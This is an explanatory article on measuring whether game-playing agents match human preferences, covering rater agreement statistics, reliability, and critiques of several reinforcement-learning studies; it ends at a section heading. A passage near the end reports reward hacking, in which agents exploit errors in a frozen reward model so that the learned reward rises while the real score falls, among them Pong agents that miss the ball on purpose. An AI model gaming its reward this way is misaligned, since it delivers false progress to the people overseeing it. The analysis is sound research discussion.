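# How to tell whether a game agent matches human preferences: behavioural metrics, human judges and their reliability

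## What is measured, and how agreement between judges is calculated

A game agent is a program that chooses actions in a game, as an opponent, teammate, character or stand-in for a player. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the program plays the game many times and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more points under a scoring rule. In the simplest case, the rule rewards winning. Developers increasingly have other aims too, such as an agent that plays in a style people like, plays as people do, or avoids acts people find wrong. Success at these aims is harder to measure, because the final score shows who won but not whether the agent played as anyone wanted. Researchers therefore have to ask people, or compute a substitute measure from the record of play and check it against people's judgements.

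The claim that an agent "matches human preferences" means little until someone specifies which humans and which aspect of the play. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game level with a slippery floor, a start flag and a finish line. Along the way are pits, stars and closed boxes, half of which contain a star. Falling into a pit ends the game. An agent trained on a fixed table of points for these objects settles on one way of crossing. Among human players, a cautious beginner keeps well away from the pits, a speedrunner takes the quickest line, and an achievement hunter makes detours for the stars and opens boxes in case they contain more. No single way of crossing suits all three, and the paper attributes their differences to the players' "values".

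### Skill, human-likeness, style and values

Studies of game agents often fail to distinguish four properties. Skill is how well the agent achieves the goal set by the rules, and win rate is the usual measure. Human-likeness is how closely the agent's behaviour resembles a human player's, or how closely people judge that it does. A style preference concerns how the agent plays, such as cautiously or aggressively, regardless of whether it wins. A value preference concerns which goals or acts are acceptable, such as whether the agent may harm or deceive other characters.

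On the slippery level, an agent can play like a beginner without playing the way a beginner wants. Inexperienced players sometimes slide where they did not mean to go, so a faithful imitation of a beginner would now and then slide into a pit. The beginner would dislike this, since she wants above all to stay out of the pits. An agent that never slips is more skilled but does not resemble a beginner. Value preferences do not arise here because the level contains nobody to harm or deceive, although the word "values" is easily stretched to include a taste for speed. Where value preferences do arise, they depend on the game. In a game of hidden roles, where lying is part of the rules, a player may reasonably object to a teammate that always tells the truth.

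Researchers can measure an agent's skill and its style of play from the same matches. In *RTSGAMEBENCH*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, play the real-time strategy game Beyond All Reason. They reported win rate separately from six behavioural metrics, which a program computes from logged play. The six cover resources gathered and spent, the strength of the army, the quality of its units, enemies destroyed and the share of the map in view. When the researchers removed the agent's memory in one test, its win rate in duels fell from 0.43 to 0.20, but the quality of its units stayed at 0.58, where 0.5 means parity with the opponent. A metric of playing style can therefore miss a large change in skill. None of the six metrics measures preference. They can show that an agent fields a few strong units rather than many weak ones, but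 researchers have to ask players which they would rather face.

### Whose preference, and what counts as evidence of it

"Human preference" may refer to the preferences of several different people. A game's designer may want a test agent that visits every part of a map, including parts no player would bother with. Someone watching a stream wants play that is easy to follow or exciting. An opponent may want a close match, and a teammate may care mostly that the agent does what he expects. These preferences can conflict, since an agent that attacks constantly can please a viewer but exhaust an opponent.

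It therefore helps to distinguish raters from players. Raters judge an agent's behaviour, usually from recordings, while players play with or against it. A study that uses raters measures what onlookers think, and its results can be applied to players only if the researchers can show that the two groups judge alike.

People also don't always want others to play the way they do. A speedrunner, for example, might prefer a teammate who hangs back and collects the stars. Logs of human play are good evidence of what human-like behaviour is, but they are evidence of preference only if we assume that people want an agent to behave as they do. That assumption is plausible for a stand-in that takes over a player's own character, but much weaker for an opponent.

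Economists distinguish stated preference (what people say when asked) from revealed preference (what their choices show). In a game, the stated preference might be an answer on a questionnaire after two matches. The revealed preference might be which opponent the player picks for a third match, how long she keeps playing, or whether she quits halfway. Both are imperfect measures. People praise an agent out of politeness to the experimenters, or remember only the last minute of a match. A player may also leave because dinner is ready, or ask for a rematch because she lost narrowly and wants revenge.

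What players say and what they choose can conflict without either being a mistake. A player may sincerely say that he wants a demanding opponent and then keep choosing the easy one. A studio that wants people to keep playing will care more about the choices. A researcher who wants to know what players endorse on reflection has reason to prefer the answers, or at least to collect both.

### From judgements to scores

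Researchers can collect judgements as ratings, forced choices or rankings. On a rating scale, the rater gives each clip a number, say from 1 to 5 for how human-like it looks. The numbers express amounts, but people use scales differently, and one rater's 3 may be another's 4. In a forced choice, the rater sees two clips and must pick one. This removes the problem of differing scales, but a rater who sees no difference has to guess, and the data don't distinguish a guess from a firm opinion. Some studies allow ties for that reason. In a ranking, the rater puts several clips in order. Ordering five clips gives ten pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent of each other, and the rater has more to keep in mind.

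Comparisons do not directly give each agent a score. The most common way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns every item a positive strength and assumes that people prefer A to B with probability

P(A over B) = a / (a + b),

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Researchers mostly use the formula backwards: they collect choices, then look for the strengths that make those choices most probable. If raters prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons, and B to C in two thirds, strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit exactly. The model then predicts that A would win against C in six comparisons out of seven, or about 86%, even if nobody has compared A with C.

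Only the ratio of strengths matters, so it is convenient to take logarithms. With scores s(A) = log a and s(B) = log b, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))),

and a difference in scores fixes the probability. Developers use this version to train reward models, which are networks that learn from comparisons to score behaviour as people would. Training adjusts the network until the formula gives high probability to the choices that people made.

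The Elo ratings familiar from chess have the same form. Kim and colleagues had four agents play each other, with 20 duels for each pair, and their own agent came out at 1628 points against 1562 for the runner-up. On the usual Elo scale a gap of 66 points predicts that the better agent wins 59% of the duels between the two. It actually won 14 out of 20, or 70%, which is not surprising in so small a sample, and a single score also has to fit the results against every other opponent. These were matches, so the ratings measure skill. If the 20 results had been viewers' choices between clips, identical arithmetic would have given a measure of preference. (TrueSkill, a related system, also tracks how uncertain each score is.)

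The model assumes that one line of scores can represent everybody, and the three people on the slippery level show how that can fail. Suppose each of them ranks a careful agent, a fast agent and a collecting agent:

| | Most liked | Next | Least liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | careful | collecting | fast |
| Speedrunner | fast | careful | collecting |
| Achievement hunter | collecting | fast | careful |

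Of the three people, two prefer the careful agent to the collecting one, two prefer the collecting agent to the fast one, and two prefer the fast agent to the careful one. The majority preferences form a cycle, so Bradley–Terry gives the three agents equal scores. Each person has a definite favourite, but a reader could easily take the equal scores to mean that nobody minds which agent they get.

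### Agreement between raters

Readers need to know whether the raters agree before trusting scores like these. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it often makes raters look more reliable than they are, because when raters favour the same label, many of their answers will match by chance.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck:

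κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement one would expect by chance, and it goes below 0 when raters coincide less than that. Take two raters who label 100 clips as human-like or machine-like. Each calls 80 clips human-like, and they agree on 80 clips:

| | Rater B: human-like | Rater B: machine-like |
|---|---|---|
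| Rater A: human-like | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A: machine-like | 10 | 10 |

If the two raters had assigned labels independently, both would have said "human-like" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of clips and "machine-like" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Kappa is modest despite 80% agreement because, as the table shows, rater B agreed with only half of the 20 machine-like labels that rater A gave. If each rater had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

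Researchers have no agreed threshold for an acceptable kappa. In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed calling values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but they gave no evidence for these boundaries. Kappa also depends on the number of labels. Two observers who are each right 85% of the time reach 0.49 with two equally common labels and 0.69 with ten, so kappas from a two-way forced choice and a ten-way classification are not comparable.

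Cohen's kappa covers two raters. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of them, tolerates missing answers, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Its formula is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Observed disagreement is the average difference between ratings of the same item, and expected disagreement is the average difference if the same ratings were assigned to items at random. For labels with no order, every mismatch counts equally. On an ordered scale, a mismatch between "better" and "worse" counts for more than one between "tie" and "worse".

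Kim and colleagues used alpha in this way, in an experiment where people judged games rather than agents. Four experienced players compared 20 pairs of machine-generated games. They played both games in each pair, then named the better one, or a tie, on each of three criteria. Alpha was 0.62 for how well the game matched the request behind it, 0.59 for completeness, 0.51 for fun and balance, and 0.58 for overall preference. The researchers call this moderate agreement. On the Landis and Koch scale, three of the four figures are moderate, and the 0.62 is just inside the substantial band. Under a stricter convention, common in the social sciences, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw tentative conclusions down to 0.667 and discard the rest. All four figures fall below 0.667. However, the stricter convention is best suited to content analysis, where trained readers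 apply a code book to a text, and no code book can set out how to judge fun.

Two raters' scores can correlate perfectly even if the raters never agree. This happens if one gives three clips 1, 2 and 3 and the other gives them 3, 4 and 5. In another part of their study, Kim and colleagues asked five players to rate, from 1 to 5, how far each of five mini-games called on five strategic demands, and pairs of raters correlated at 0.83 on average. This doesn't show that they agreed much better than the raters who judged fun, because correlation is a more lenient measure and some of the ratings were predictable. Four of the mini-games gave the player no ally, and the raters put the need for collaboration in those games between 1.0 and 1.2.

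Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings, such as the raters' ranking of agents and a metric's ranking. With no ties it equals 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of agents and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Suppose a metric ranks five agents as the raters do, except that it swaps the top two. Then D is 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With so few agents, high values can easily occur by chance. Four agents have only 24 possible orders, so a metric that ranks them at random has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the raters' order exactly.

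### Reliability, validity and the ceiling on correlations

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result across raters, occasions or samples. In psychological test theory, it means specifically the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored, with the rest being error. Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A program that counts an agent's jumps is perfectly reliable if it gets the same count every time, but repeating the count can't show whether jumps have anything to do with looking human, which is a question of validity.

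High agreement among people does not show that their ratings are valid either. If raters share a belief that machines play well, they might all judge an agent human because it plays badly, and their ratings would measure lack of skill. One check is to correlate the human-likeness scores with win rate across many agents. If the correlation is very strong, whether positive or negative, there is no good evidence that the study measured human-likeness separately from skill.

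Reliability does, however, limit how well validity can show up in the data. The usual way to validate an automatic metric is to correlate it with human ratings, and noise in either one pulls the correlation down. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives Spearman's formula for the effect, known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

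If a metric has no error and tracks people's real opinions exactly, its observed correlation with raters whose reliability is 0.6 will be about 1 × √(1 × 0.6), or 0.77. The shortfall comes entirely from the raters, though a reader may attribute it to the metric. If the metric's reliability is 0.8, the highest expected correlation drops to 0.69.

Differences between agents shrink in the same way. If two agents truly differ by half a standard deviation in how much people like them, raters with a reliability of 0.6 will show a difference of about 0.39 standard deviations. According to *A standard for test reliability in group research*, a larger sample can make up for this when the aim is only to test whether a difference exists, and raising reliability beyond 0.80 has a limited effect on results. The formula supports the second point, since the ceiling for a perfect metric is 0.89 at a reliability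 of 0.8 and rises only to 0.95 at 0.9.

A reliability figure means different things for one rater and for the average of several. If raters differ only because of independent errors, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one. With r = 0.6, the average of five raters reaches 0.88, and the ceiling for a perfect metric rises from 0.77 to 0.94. Kappa and alpha are not quite the shares of variation that these formulas use, so a ceiling calculated from them is only a rough guide.

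Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the raters' and the metric's reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. For example, if the observed correlation is 0.5, the raters' reliability is 0.6 and the metric has no error, the estimate is 0.65. This correction has little bias in principle, but it is very unstable in small or noisy samples.

 

*Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a simulation that used realistic values from psychological tests of self-control. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though no correlation can exceed 1.

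A corrected figure therefore needs a margin of error that includes the uncertainty of the reliabilities themselves. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* derives one. Write c for the observed correlation, r and q for the two reliabilities, and s(c), s(r) and s(q) for their standard errors. If the three estimates are independent, the squared standard error of the corrected correlation is

s(c)² / (rq) + (c² / (4rq)) × (s(r)² / r² + s(q)² / q²).

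Suppose that, in the example, the observed correlation of 0.5 and the raters' reliability of 0.6 each have a standard error of 0.1, and that the metric has no measurement error. The corrected correlation of 0.65 then has a standard error of 0.14 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.92, so the metric could be mediocre or excellent.

### What low agreement can mean

All these formulas count disagreement as error, and sometimes it is. Raters who work fast for little pay may click without watching. A researcher can detect this by showing some pairs of clips twice, since careless raters will contradict themselves as well as others. Better screening helps, and so does averaging over more raters, because random errors cancel.

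Careful raters may also disagree because they understand the question differently. If asked which of two agents is "better", one may think of winning and another of how pleasant the agent is to play with. Repeating clips will not reveal this, because each rater will answer consistently, but a clearer question should raise agreement. Differing interpretations may have affected the fun and balance criterion in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. They attribute its low alpha to its being the most subjective of the three criteria, but it also asked raters to combine enjoyment, fair difficulty, control over the outcome and sustained tension in one answer, and two people with identical impressions could weigh those differently. With only 20 pairs of games, the gap between 0.51 and 0.62 could also be due to chance.

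Low agreement may also mean that the raters want different things. With the rankings given earlier, the beginner, the speedrunner and the achievement hunter would agree in only one third of cases if a researcher compared their choices two people at a time, whereas coin-tossing would give one half. An analyst who looked only at agreement would discard the data as worse than noise, although each person answered with perfect consistency. Adding more raters of the same three kinds would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the average, a tie that describes none of them. It would help more to look for groups of raters who agree among themselves and to score the agents separately for each group.

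## Agents aligned to simulated players

The slippery level and its three players come from a paper by Liu and colleagues, whose central claim is that a game agent can learn human styles and values from a few recordings. They report that their method, ALIGN-GAP, aligned agents better than rival methods on 17 of 21 tasks. In all 21, the behaviour to be matched came from simulated players rather than people. Simulated players are programs whose behaviour or choices stand in for a human's. They may be trained agents, written rules or, more recently, language models acting a persona. Researchers have good reasons for using them, but the results hold for people only if the programs behave or choose as people would, which needs to be checked.

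### How ALIGN-GAP trains an agent

ALIGN-GAP starts with an agent that already scores well and a small set of recordings of the players it should resemble. The first step is to train a reward model on short segments of play, each a sequence of game states and actions. The network gives every segment a score R, and training adjusts the network to minimise

loss = −log σ(R(human segment) − R(agent segment)),

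where σ turns the difference in scores into the Bradley–Terry probability that the human segment wins. Normally somebody has compared the two items before anyone fits that formula. Here the procedure simply declares the human segment the winner of every pair, whatever happens in it, so a beginner's slide into a pit counts as preferred to the agent's clean crossing.

The network therefore learns to tell two sources apart, and it can use any difference between them to do so. That difference could be a liking for stars, clumsiness, or the occasional random actions that the researchers had the agent take during recording. When Liu and colleagues tested the reward model on recordings not used in training, it gave the human ones higher scores than the agent's. This confirms that the model can recognise the source, but it is not evidence that players like what the model rewards.

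The obvious next step would be to retrain the agent on R alone, but the researchers found that agents then tended to forget how to play. They made two changes. Calibration subtracts the score that the original agent's actions would have earned in the same situations, so the agent gains only by doing something that the model prefers and that it did not do before. The researchers also phase in the new reward gradually:

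reward = (1 − α) × game reward + α × calibrated score,

where α rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, the game's own points no longer count.

### Who the "humans" were

In twelve of the 21 tasks, an agent learns to make a simulated body (HalfCheetah, Walker2d or Hopper) run or hop. The standard reward adds up three parts: a reward for staying healthy (for Walker2d, roughly, staying upright), a reward for moving forward, and a penalty for effort. Liu and colleagues changed the weights of these parts to simulate people with different preferences.

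| | Staying healthy | Moving forward | Penalty for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Human" A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Human" B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Human" C | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| "Human" D | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The researchers trained a separate agent on each set of weights, called it a human proxy, and recorded 10 episodes of it as the human data. The proxies move differently. Pictures in the paper show one Walker2d taking long strides and another leaning forward, and one Hopper making large leaps where another takes small steps. These can reasonably be called styles, but the researchers neither chose them for their appeal to people nor compared them with human behaviour. As on the slippery level, the test does not involve value preferences.

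The proxies also differ from the original agent in skill. In seven of the twelve tasks, the proxy outscored the original agent on that agent's own reward. On HalfCheetah, for instance, proxy B reached 125.32 and the original agent 103.05. In those tasks, an agent could become more like the simulated human player just by getting better at running.

### What a small return gap means

The paper measures alignment mainly by the return gap. A return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode, and the gap is the aligned agent's return minus the proxy's, with both scored on the standard reward. The claim about 17 of 21 tasks is based on this measure. ALIGN-GAP has the smallest gap in nine of the twelve locomotion tasks and eight of the nine Atari tasks.

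On HalfCheetah with proxy A, the original agent's return was 103.05 and the proxy's was 2.2. After alignment the gap was −0.86, so the agent's return had fallen to about 1.3. Proxy A gets no reward for moving forward and is still penalised for effort, so its best policy is roughly to keep still, which fits a return of 2.2. A body twitching on its back would also earn very little, so the close match in returns doesn't show that the agent moves like the proxy. A new agent trained only to imitate the recordings had a gap of −4.07, and retraining the original agent directly on the reward model gave −2.51. All three methods produced an agent that hardly advances, and their ranking depended on differences of a few points on a scale where the original agent scored 103.

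Suppose that on the slippery level, finishing is worth 10 points, each star 5, and a fall into a pit −10. The cautious beginner walks round the pits, ignores the stars and finishes with 10 points. A reckless agent grabs four stars and then falls into a pit, also scoring 10. The return gap is zero, even though the agent did what the beginner most wanted to avoid.

Liu and colleagues concede in an appendix that similar performance does not necessarily mean that an agent's style matches human preferences. They refer readers to pictures of the agents for style.

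Averaging can also hide large gaps, because positive and negative gaps cancel. On Walker2d with proxy B, the mean gap over five training runs was −2.87, with a reported spread of 26.06. Some runs must have ended far from the proxy's return, and the mean is small because the overshoots and undershoots were similar in size.

The paper uses a better measure for the locomotion tasks. The researchers scored nine agents with the reward that had trained the proxy, then ranked them by how close they came to the proxy's score. The nine included the unmodified original agent and two reduced versions of ALIGN-GAP. The reward model never has access to that reward's weights, so the ranking tests whether the method can recover a hidden objective from 10 episodes. ALIGN-GAP came first in ten of the twelve tasks, second in one and third in one, which is a good result for the method as an algorithm.

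The two measures can give very different rankings. On Hopper with proxy A, fine-tuning the original agent to copy the recordings left a return gap of 0.01, the smallest of any method, but that agent ranked only fifth under the proxy's reward. An agent that learned by copying from scratch ranked second, even though it missed the proxy's return of 30.74 by 23.3 points.

Even the proxy's own reward is a sum, and different behaviour can produce the same sum. Take an invented case with proxy D on Walker2d:

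| | Upright | Forward | Effort | Return, standard weights | Return, weights D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 40 | 50 | 10 | 80 | −10 |
| Agent | 20 | 70 | 10 | 80 | −10 |

The proxy moves slowly and stays upright, while the agent sprints and falls early. Both the return gap and the ranking would indicate a perfect match. A study could detect the difference by reporting the three parts separately, and could also measure the gait itself, such as stride length or body angle.

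### The correlation of 0.87

The only number in the paper that involves human judgement is a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between the rankings under the proxies' rewards and "human evaluations", which Liu and colleagues say substantiates the rankings. They do not state in the main text or the appendices how many people did the evaluating, who those people were, what they judged, or how far they agreed with each other. Liu and colleagues also do not say how many agents and tasks the correlation covers.

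How strongly the 0.87 correlation counts as evidence depends on the missing details. The original agent came last in all twelve tasks and ALIGN-GAP usually came first, so some of the comparisons were probably easy. If raters placed only those two agents correctly and ordered the other seven at random, the expected correlation over nine agents would be 0.53. The reported 0.87 is clearly higher, but it would be far weaker evidence if it came from a single ranking of nine agents than if it came from twelve separate rankings by several independent raters.

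The reliability of human rankings also limits how strongly they can correlate with the ranking under the proxy's reward. If the proxy's ranking contains no error, an expected correlation of 0.87 requires human rankings with a reliability of at least 0.76. That is plausible when several people judge whether two gaits look alike and their answers are averaged, but it would be surprisingly high for a question about what people like.

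The evaluators seem to have judged resemblance, since the researchers present the correlation alongside a comparison of the agents' movements with the proxy's. If so, the correlation supports the claim that people can see which agents move like the proxy, but it doesn't show whether anyone would prefer to play with those agents.

### Atari recordings without human players

For the other nine tasks, Liu and colleagues used the Atari games Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Alien. They took recorded play from a public dataset and grouped it with UMAP, a technique that places similar recordings near each other on a map. They kept three groups per game, with 10 episodes in each, and treated each group as one human preference. For Space Invaders, they describe "human players" who attack particular columns of invaders, or mainly those on the left.

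The dataset records DQN agents, an early kind of deep reinforcement learning program, playing 60 Atari games, and it contains no human play. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) describe training five agents per game for 200 million frames each and storing every step. The recordings range from the play of an untrained network to that of a fully trained one. A quarter of the time, the environment repeated the agent's previous action regardless of what the agent had chosen, which is a standard way to make the games less predictable.

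This origin suggests that the three "preferences" may simply reflect different stages of training, in which case the method was teaching a competent agent to play like a less trained one. The groups' scores differ enough to make this plausible. In Alien they average 460, 740 and 982 points, against 3,069 for the agent to be aligned. In Pac-Man they average 148, 207 and 522, against 2,252. Nobody seems to have checked whether the groups correspond to anything a player would recognise as a preference.

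The agents also match the recordings less closely than the win count suggests. For the lowest-scoring Pac-Man group, ALIGN-GAP's agent came closest of the five methods to the recordings' average of 148 points, but its score was still 134 points higher, nearly double that average.

### A rule in place of a game designer

By contrast, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, used recordings of real players and simulated the preferences. The recordings came from Bleeding Edge, a console game in which two teams of four fight. Players start each match on a launch island and cross it to one of three jumppads, which throw them onto the main island. The crossing takes about ten seconds at best.

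The researchers first trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. In 1,000 test runs, it reached one of the three jumppads 56% of the time. They then trained it further on 300 successful crossings, 100 for each jumppad, which raised the figure to 89%. The agent now used all three jumppads, as people do, but the researchers wanted it to use only one.

The preferences came from a rule that ranked runs reaching the chosen jumppad first, runs reaching another jumppad second, and runs reaching none last. Within each group, shorter runs ranked higher. The researchers applied this rule to pairs of recorded runs and trained a reward model on the results. With only about 100 comparisons, the model ranked more than 90% of pairs from runs outside its training data the same way as the rule.

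The measure of success was how often the agent reached the chosen jumppad. With the left one as the target, the agent learned to go there consistently within 9,600 episodes, or about a day of play. With the right one, its success rate reached only about 40% in the same time. This was because only 1% of the agent's earlier runs that had reached the right jumppad began on the right-hand side, so an agent that started there almost never found the reward. An extra round of imitation training on the top fifth of runs, as scored by the reward model, solved the problem.

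This count is a fully valid measure of whether an agent goes to the left jumppad, because it counts exactly that. It is much weaker evidence that the agent would please anyone. Jelley and colleagues note that players may want different jumppads depending on where their opponents are, so an agent with a perfect score could still be an irritating teammate. They list the synthetic preferences as a limitation and expect most games to need feedback from a human designer, which would introduce errors.

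### Why researchers simulate preferences

Cost is the usual reason given for simulating preferences, though human judgements of short clips can be cheap. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for the same experiment cost about $25. Simulation saves money mainly when many comparisons are needed. Jelley and colleagues recorded 1,000 training runs, which give 499,500 possible pairs, and trained reward models on between 100 and about 500,000 comparisons. At 750 judgements an hour, one person would need more than 660 hours to make the largest set.

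Simulated labels also make an experiment repeatable. A rule gives the same label to the same behaviour every time, so a second team can reproduce the labels, and a difference between two training methods can't be due to one having more careful raters.

The best argument for using simulated players is that the researcher knows what they prefer. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes why an agent trained on preferences might play badly. The reward model may have failed to fit the labels, or the agent may have failed to maximise the learned reward. If people supplied the labels, they may also have made mistakes or wanted something other than a high score. Labels generated from the game score rule out both human causes, so the researcher can then find out whether the reward model or the agent is at fault.

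Simulated players are therefore a sound way to test whether an algorithm can learn a preference when given the right data. Such tests don't show whether the simulated preference resembles a human one, but a few studies have used both simulated and human labels in the same system.

### Human and synthetic labels compared

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to train agents in seven Atari games and on eight simulated robots. While an agent practised, a person repeatedly watched two clips of its play, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, declared a tie or said that they could not tell. A reward model learned from these answers and supplied the reward that the agent trained on. For comparison, a program took the person's place and always picked the clip that had earned more of the game's reward.

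On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as a synthetic set 40% smaller. On Q*bert, the agent trained with human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Human labels did better than synthetic ones on the driving game Enduro, because people gave credit for getting closer to the car ahead, while the score counts only cars already passed. On the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged body, where they were clearly better.

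The agreement between human and synthetic labels is limited support for the substitution, because the researchers had asked people to apply the program's criterion rather than express their own tastes. They told people that in Space Invaders shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad, and they gave similar guidance for every other game. The Ant result also reflects their instructions, since they told raters to prefer a robot that stood upright. They also removed a penalty on torque from the robots' rewards because people can't see torque in a video, so the synthetic labels no longer depended on something the raters couldn't judge.

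The evidence is thin in other ways. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, whereas results with synthetic labels are averaged over three runs on Atari and five on the robot tasks. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers did the labelling. Christiano and colleagues suggest that inconsistency between contractors may explain some of the shortfall, but they don't report a figure for how much the contractors agreed.

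One of their experiments comes closer to a style preference. The researchers trained an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, a behaviour the game's score does not reward. After about 1,300 comparisons, the agent kept almost exactly even with other cars for much of the time, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers labelled the comparisons themselves and judged the outcome from videos. A program that reads the game score could not have supplied these labels, and this is the kind of case where a developer would most want human labels.

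A year later, Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine Atari games, using up to 6,800 labels per game and recordings of an expert player to start the agent off. Human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider. The two performed similarly in most games, and human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

To find out why, the researchers estimated a human labelling error rate of 5% to 10% and reran the synthetic experiments with random errors at various rates. Errors at the human rate greatly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in most other games, so random mistakes could explain only part of the difference.

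The remaining failures came from what the raters were trying to teach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring a dangerous temple, the rater marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart. Raters also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped some agents in repetitive movements that made no progress.

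The human labels may have reflected preferences that game score, the study's measure for every agent, does not capture. Someone who dislikes watching the character die, for example, might prefer an agent that dies less, even if its score makes it count as a failure. But the labels presumably did not produce what the raters wanted either, since they are unlikely to have wanted a Pong agent that misses the ball on purpose. The raters were giving hints about how to play well, and training the reward model on those hints turned them into the goal. Synthetic labels based on the score would not have revealed this problem.

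### When the learned reward rises and the score falls

The same experiments show that a reward model can be a misleading measure. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. During training, the reward that the model assigned to the agent kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

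A reward model is accurate mainly for the kind of play it was trained on. An agent in training tries many things, including some that no rater has seen, and the model will overrate a few of them. Since the agent learns to do whatever earns a high score, it learns to exploit these errors, which researchers call reward hacking. In normal training, raters keep receiving new clips and mark the odd behaviour down as soon as it becomes common, which corrects the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, although scores also dropped temporarily in normal training, especially when labels were noisy.

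Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar when they collected all their labels at the start. On Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. In both studies, the researchers used synthetic labels for these tests and could recognise the failure because they had the true score. With human preferences and no score, the rising learned reward would have looked like progress.

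This matters for ALIGN-GAP, whose reward model learns from a fixed set of 10 episodes and gets no new labels while the agent trains. When Liu and colleagues retrained an agent directly on that model, without calibration or the gradual change of reward, its return on HalfCheetah with proxy C ended 105.39 points below the proxy's 105.27, at about zero. They attribute such collapses to forgetting, but an agent that had found a loophole in the reward model could have ended up with the same return. One could tell these explanations apart by plotting the learned score and the return during training, but the paper does not report the two together.

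### Making simulated raters less perfect

Human labels can contain errors, so it is natural to add errors to simulated ones. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz wrote in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) that most earlier work on learning from preferences had not tested how well methods withstand labelling mistakes. Their method learns what preferred clips have in common and rewards similarity to that. They tested it at several error rates on simulated control tasks, and its learned rewards correlated better with the true ones than those of rival methods did. *PB²* (2025) also reports that training a population of agents together makes learning more robust to inconsistent labels.

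Simulated errors have become more elaborate. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) gives each simulated user a utility function over features of the agent's behaviour, then distorts the user's choices in five ways, following an earlier benchmark called B-Pref. The user may be short-sighted, choose randomly between similar clips, make outright mistakes, skip some pairs or call close ones equal. A short-sighted user gives step t of an L-step clip a weight of γ^(L−t), with γ below 1. With γ = 0.9 and 25 steps, the first step counts only 8% as much as the last, so the user judges mostly by how the clip ends, as a person might.

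The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares random errors with errors that depend on what happens in the clip. Existing filters find random errors fairly easily, because an isolated wrong label conflicts with the labels of similar clips. They have much more trouble when raters consistently misjudge one kind of behaviour, because the wrong labels agree with each other. The Pong and Breakout raters who rewarded hitting the ball would be an example. Christiano and colleagues guarded only against random error, by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time.

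A comparison of human labels with a known reward suggests that the systematic part of their disagreement can be very large. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examines two sets of human judgements about a simulated robot hand that handles a pen, and finds that 60% of the labels in one set and 55% in the other contradict the task's reward. The paper describes the data as exceptionally noisy, but random labels would contradict the reward only about half the time. If both clips in a pair win equally often, 60% contradiction means a kappa of −0.2 between the raters and the reward. The 55% could be due to chance if the sample is small. If the 60% holds up, the raters were probably judging something real that the reward leaves out, or could not see what it measures.

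The same paper adds random errors to synthetic labels on another set of tasks and finds that every preference-based method gets worse as the error rate nears 50%. This is expected, because labels with a 50% error rate carry no information about the reward. The result doesn't show how the human raters judged the pen clips.

Most of these recent tests use simulated robots, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to games. Like the simpler simulations, they are also limited to preferences that the researchers specified. The users in *To Go Far, Go Together* can want different things, but only in terms of the features written into their utility functions. The five distortions make the users' answers reflect those preferences less accurately, but don't add new ones. For example, a simulated user based on the score in Montezuma's Revenge could be short-sighted, careless and undecided, but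 it still would never object to the character dying.

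## Human judges watching navigation: the Navigation Turing Test

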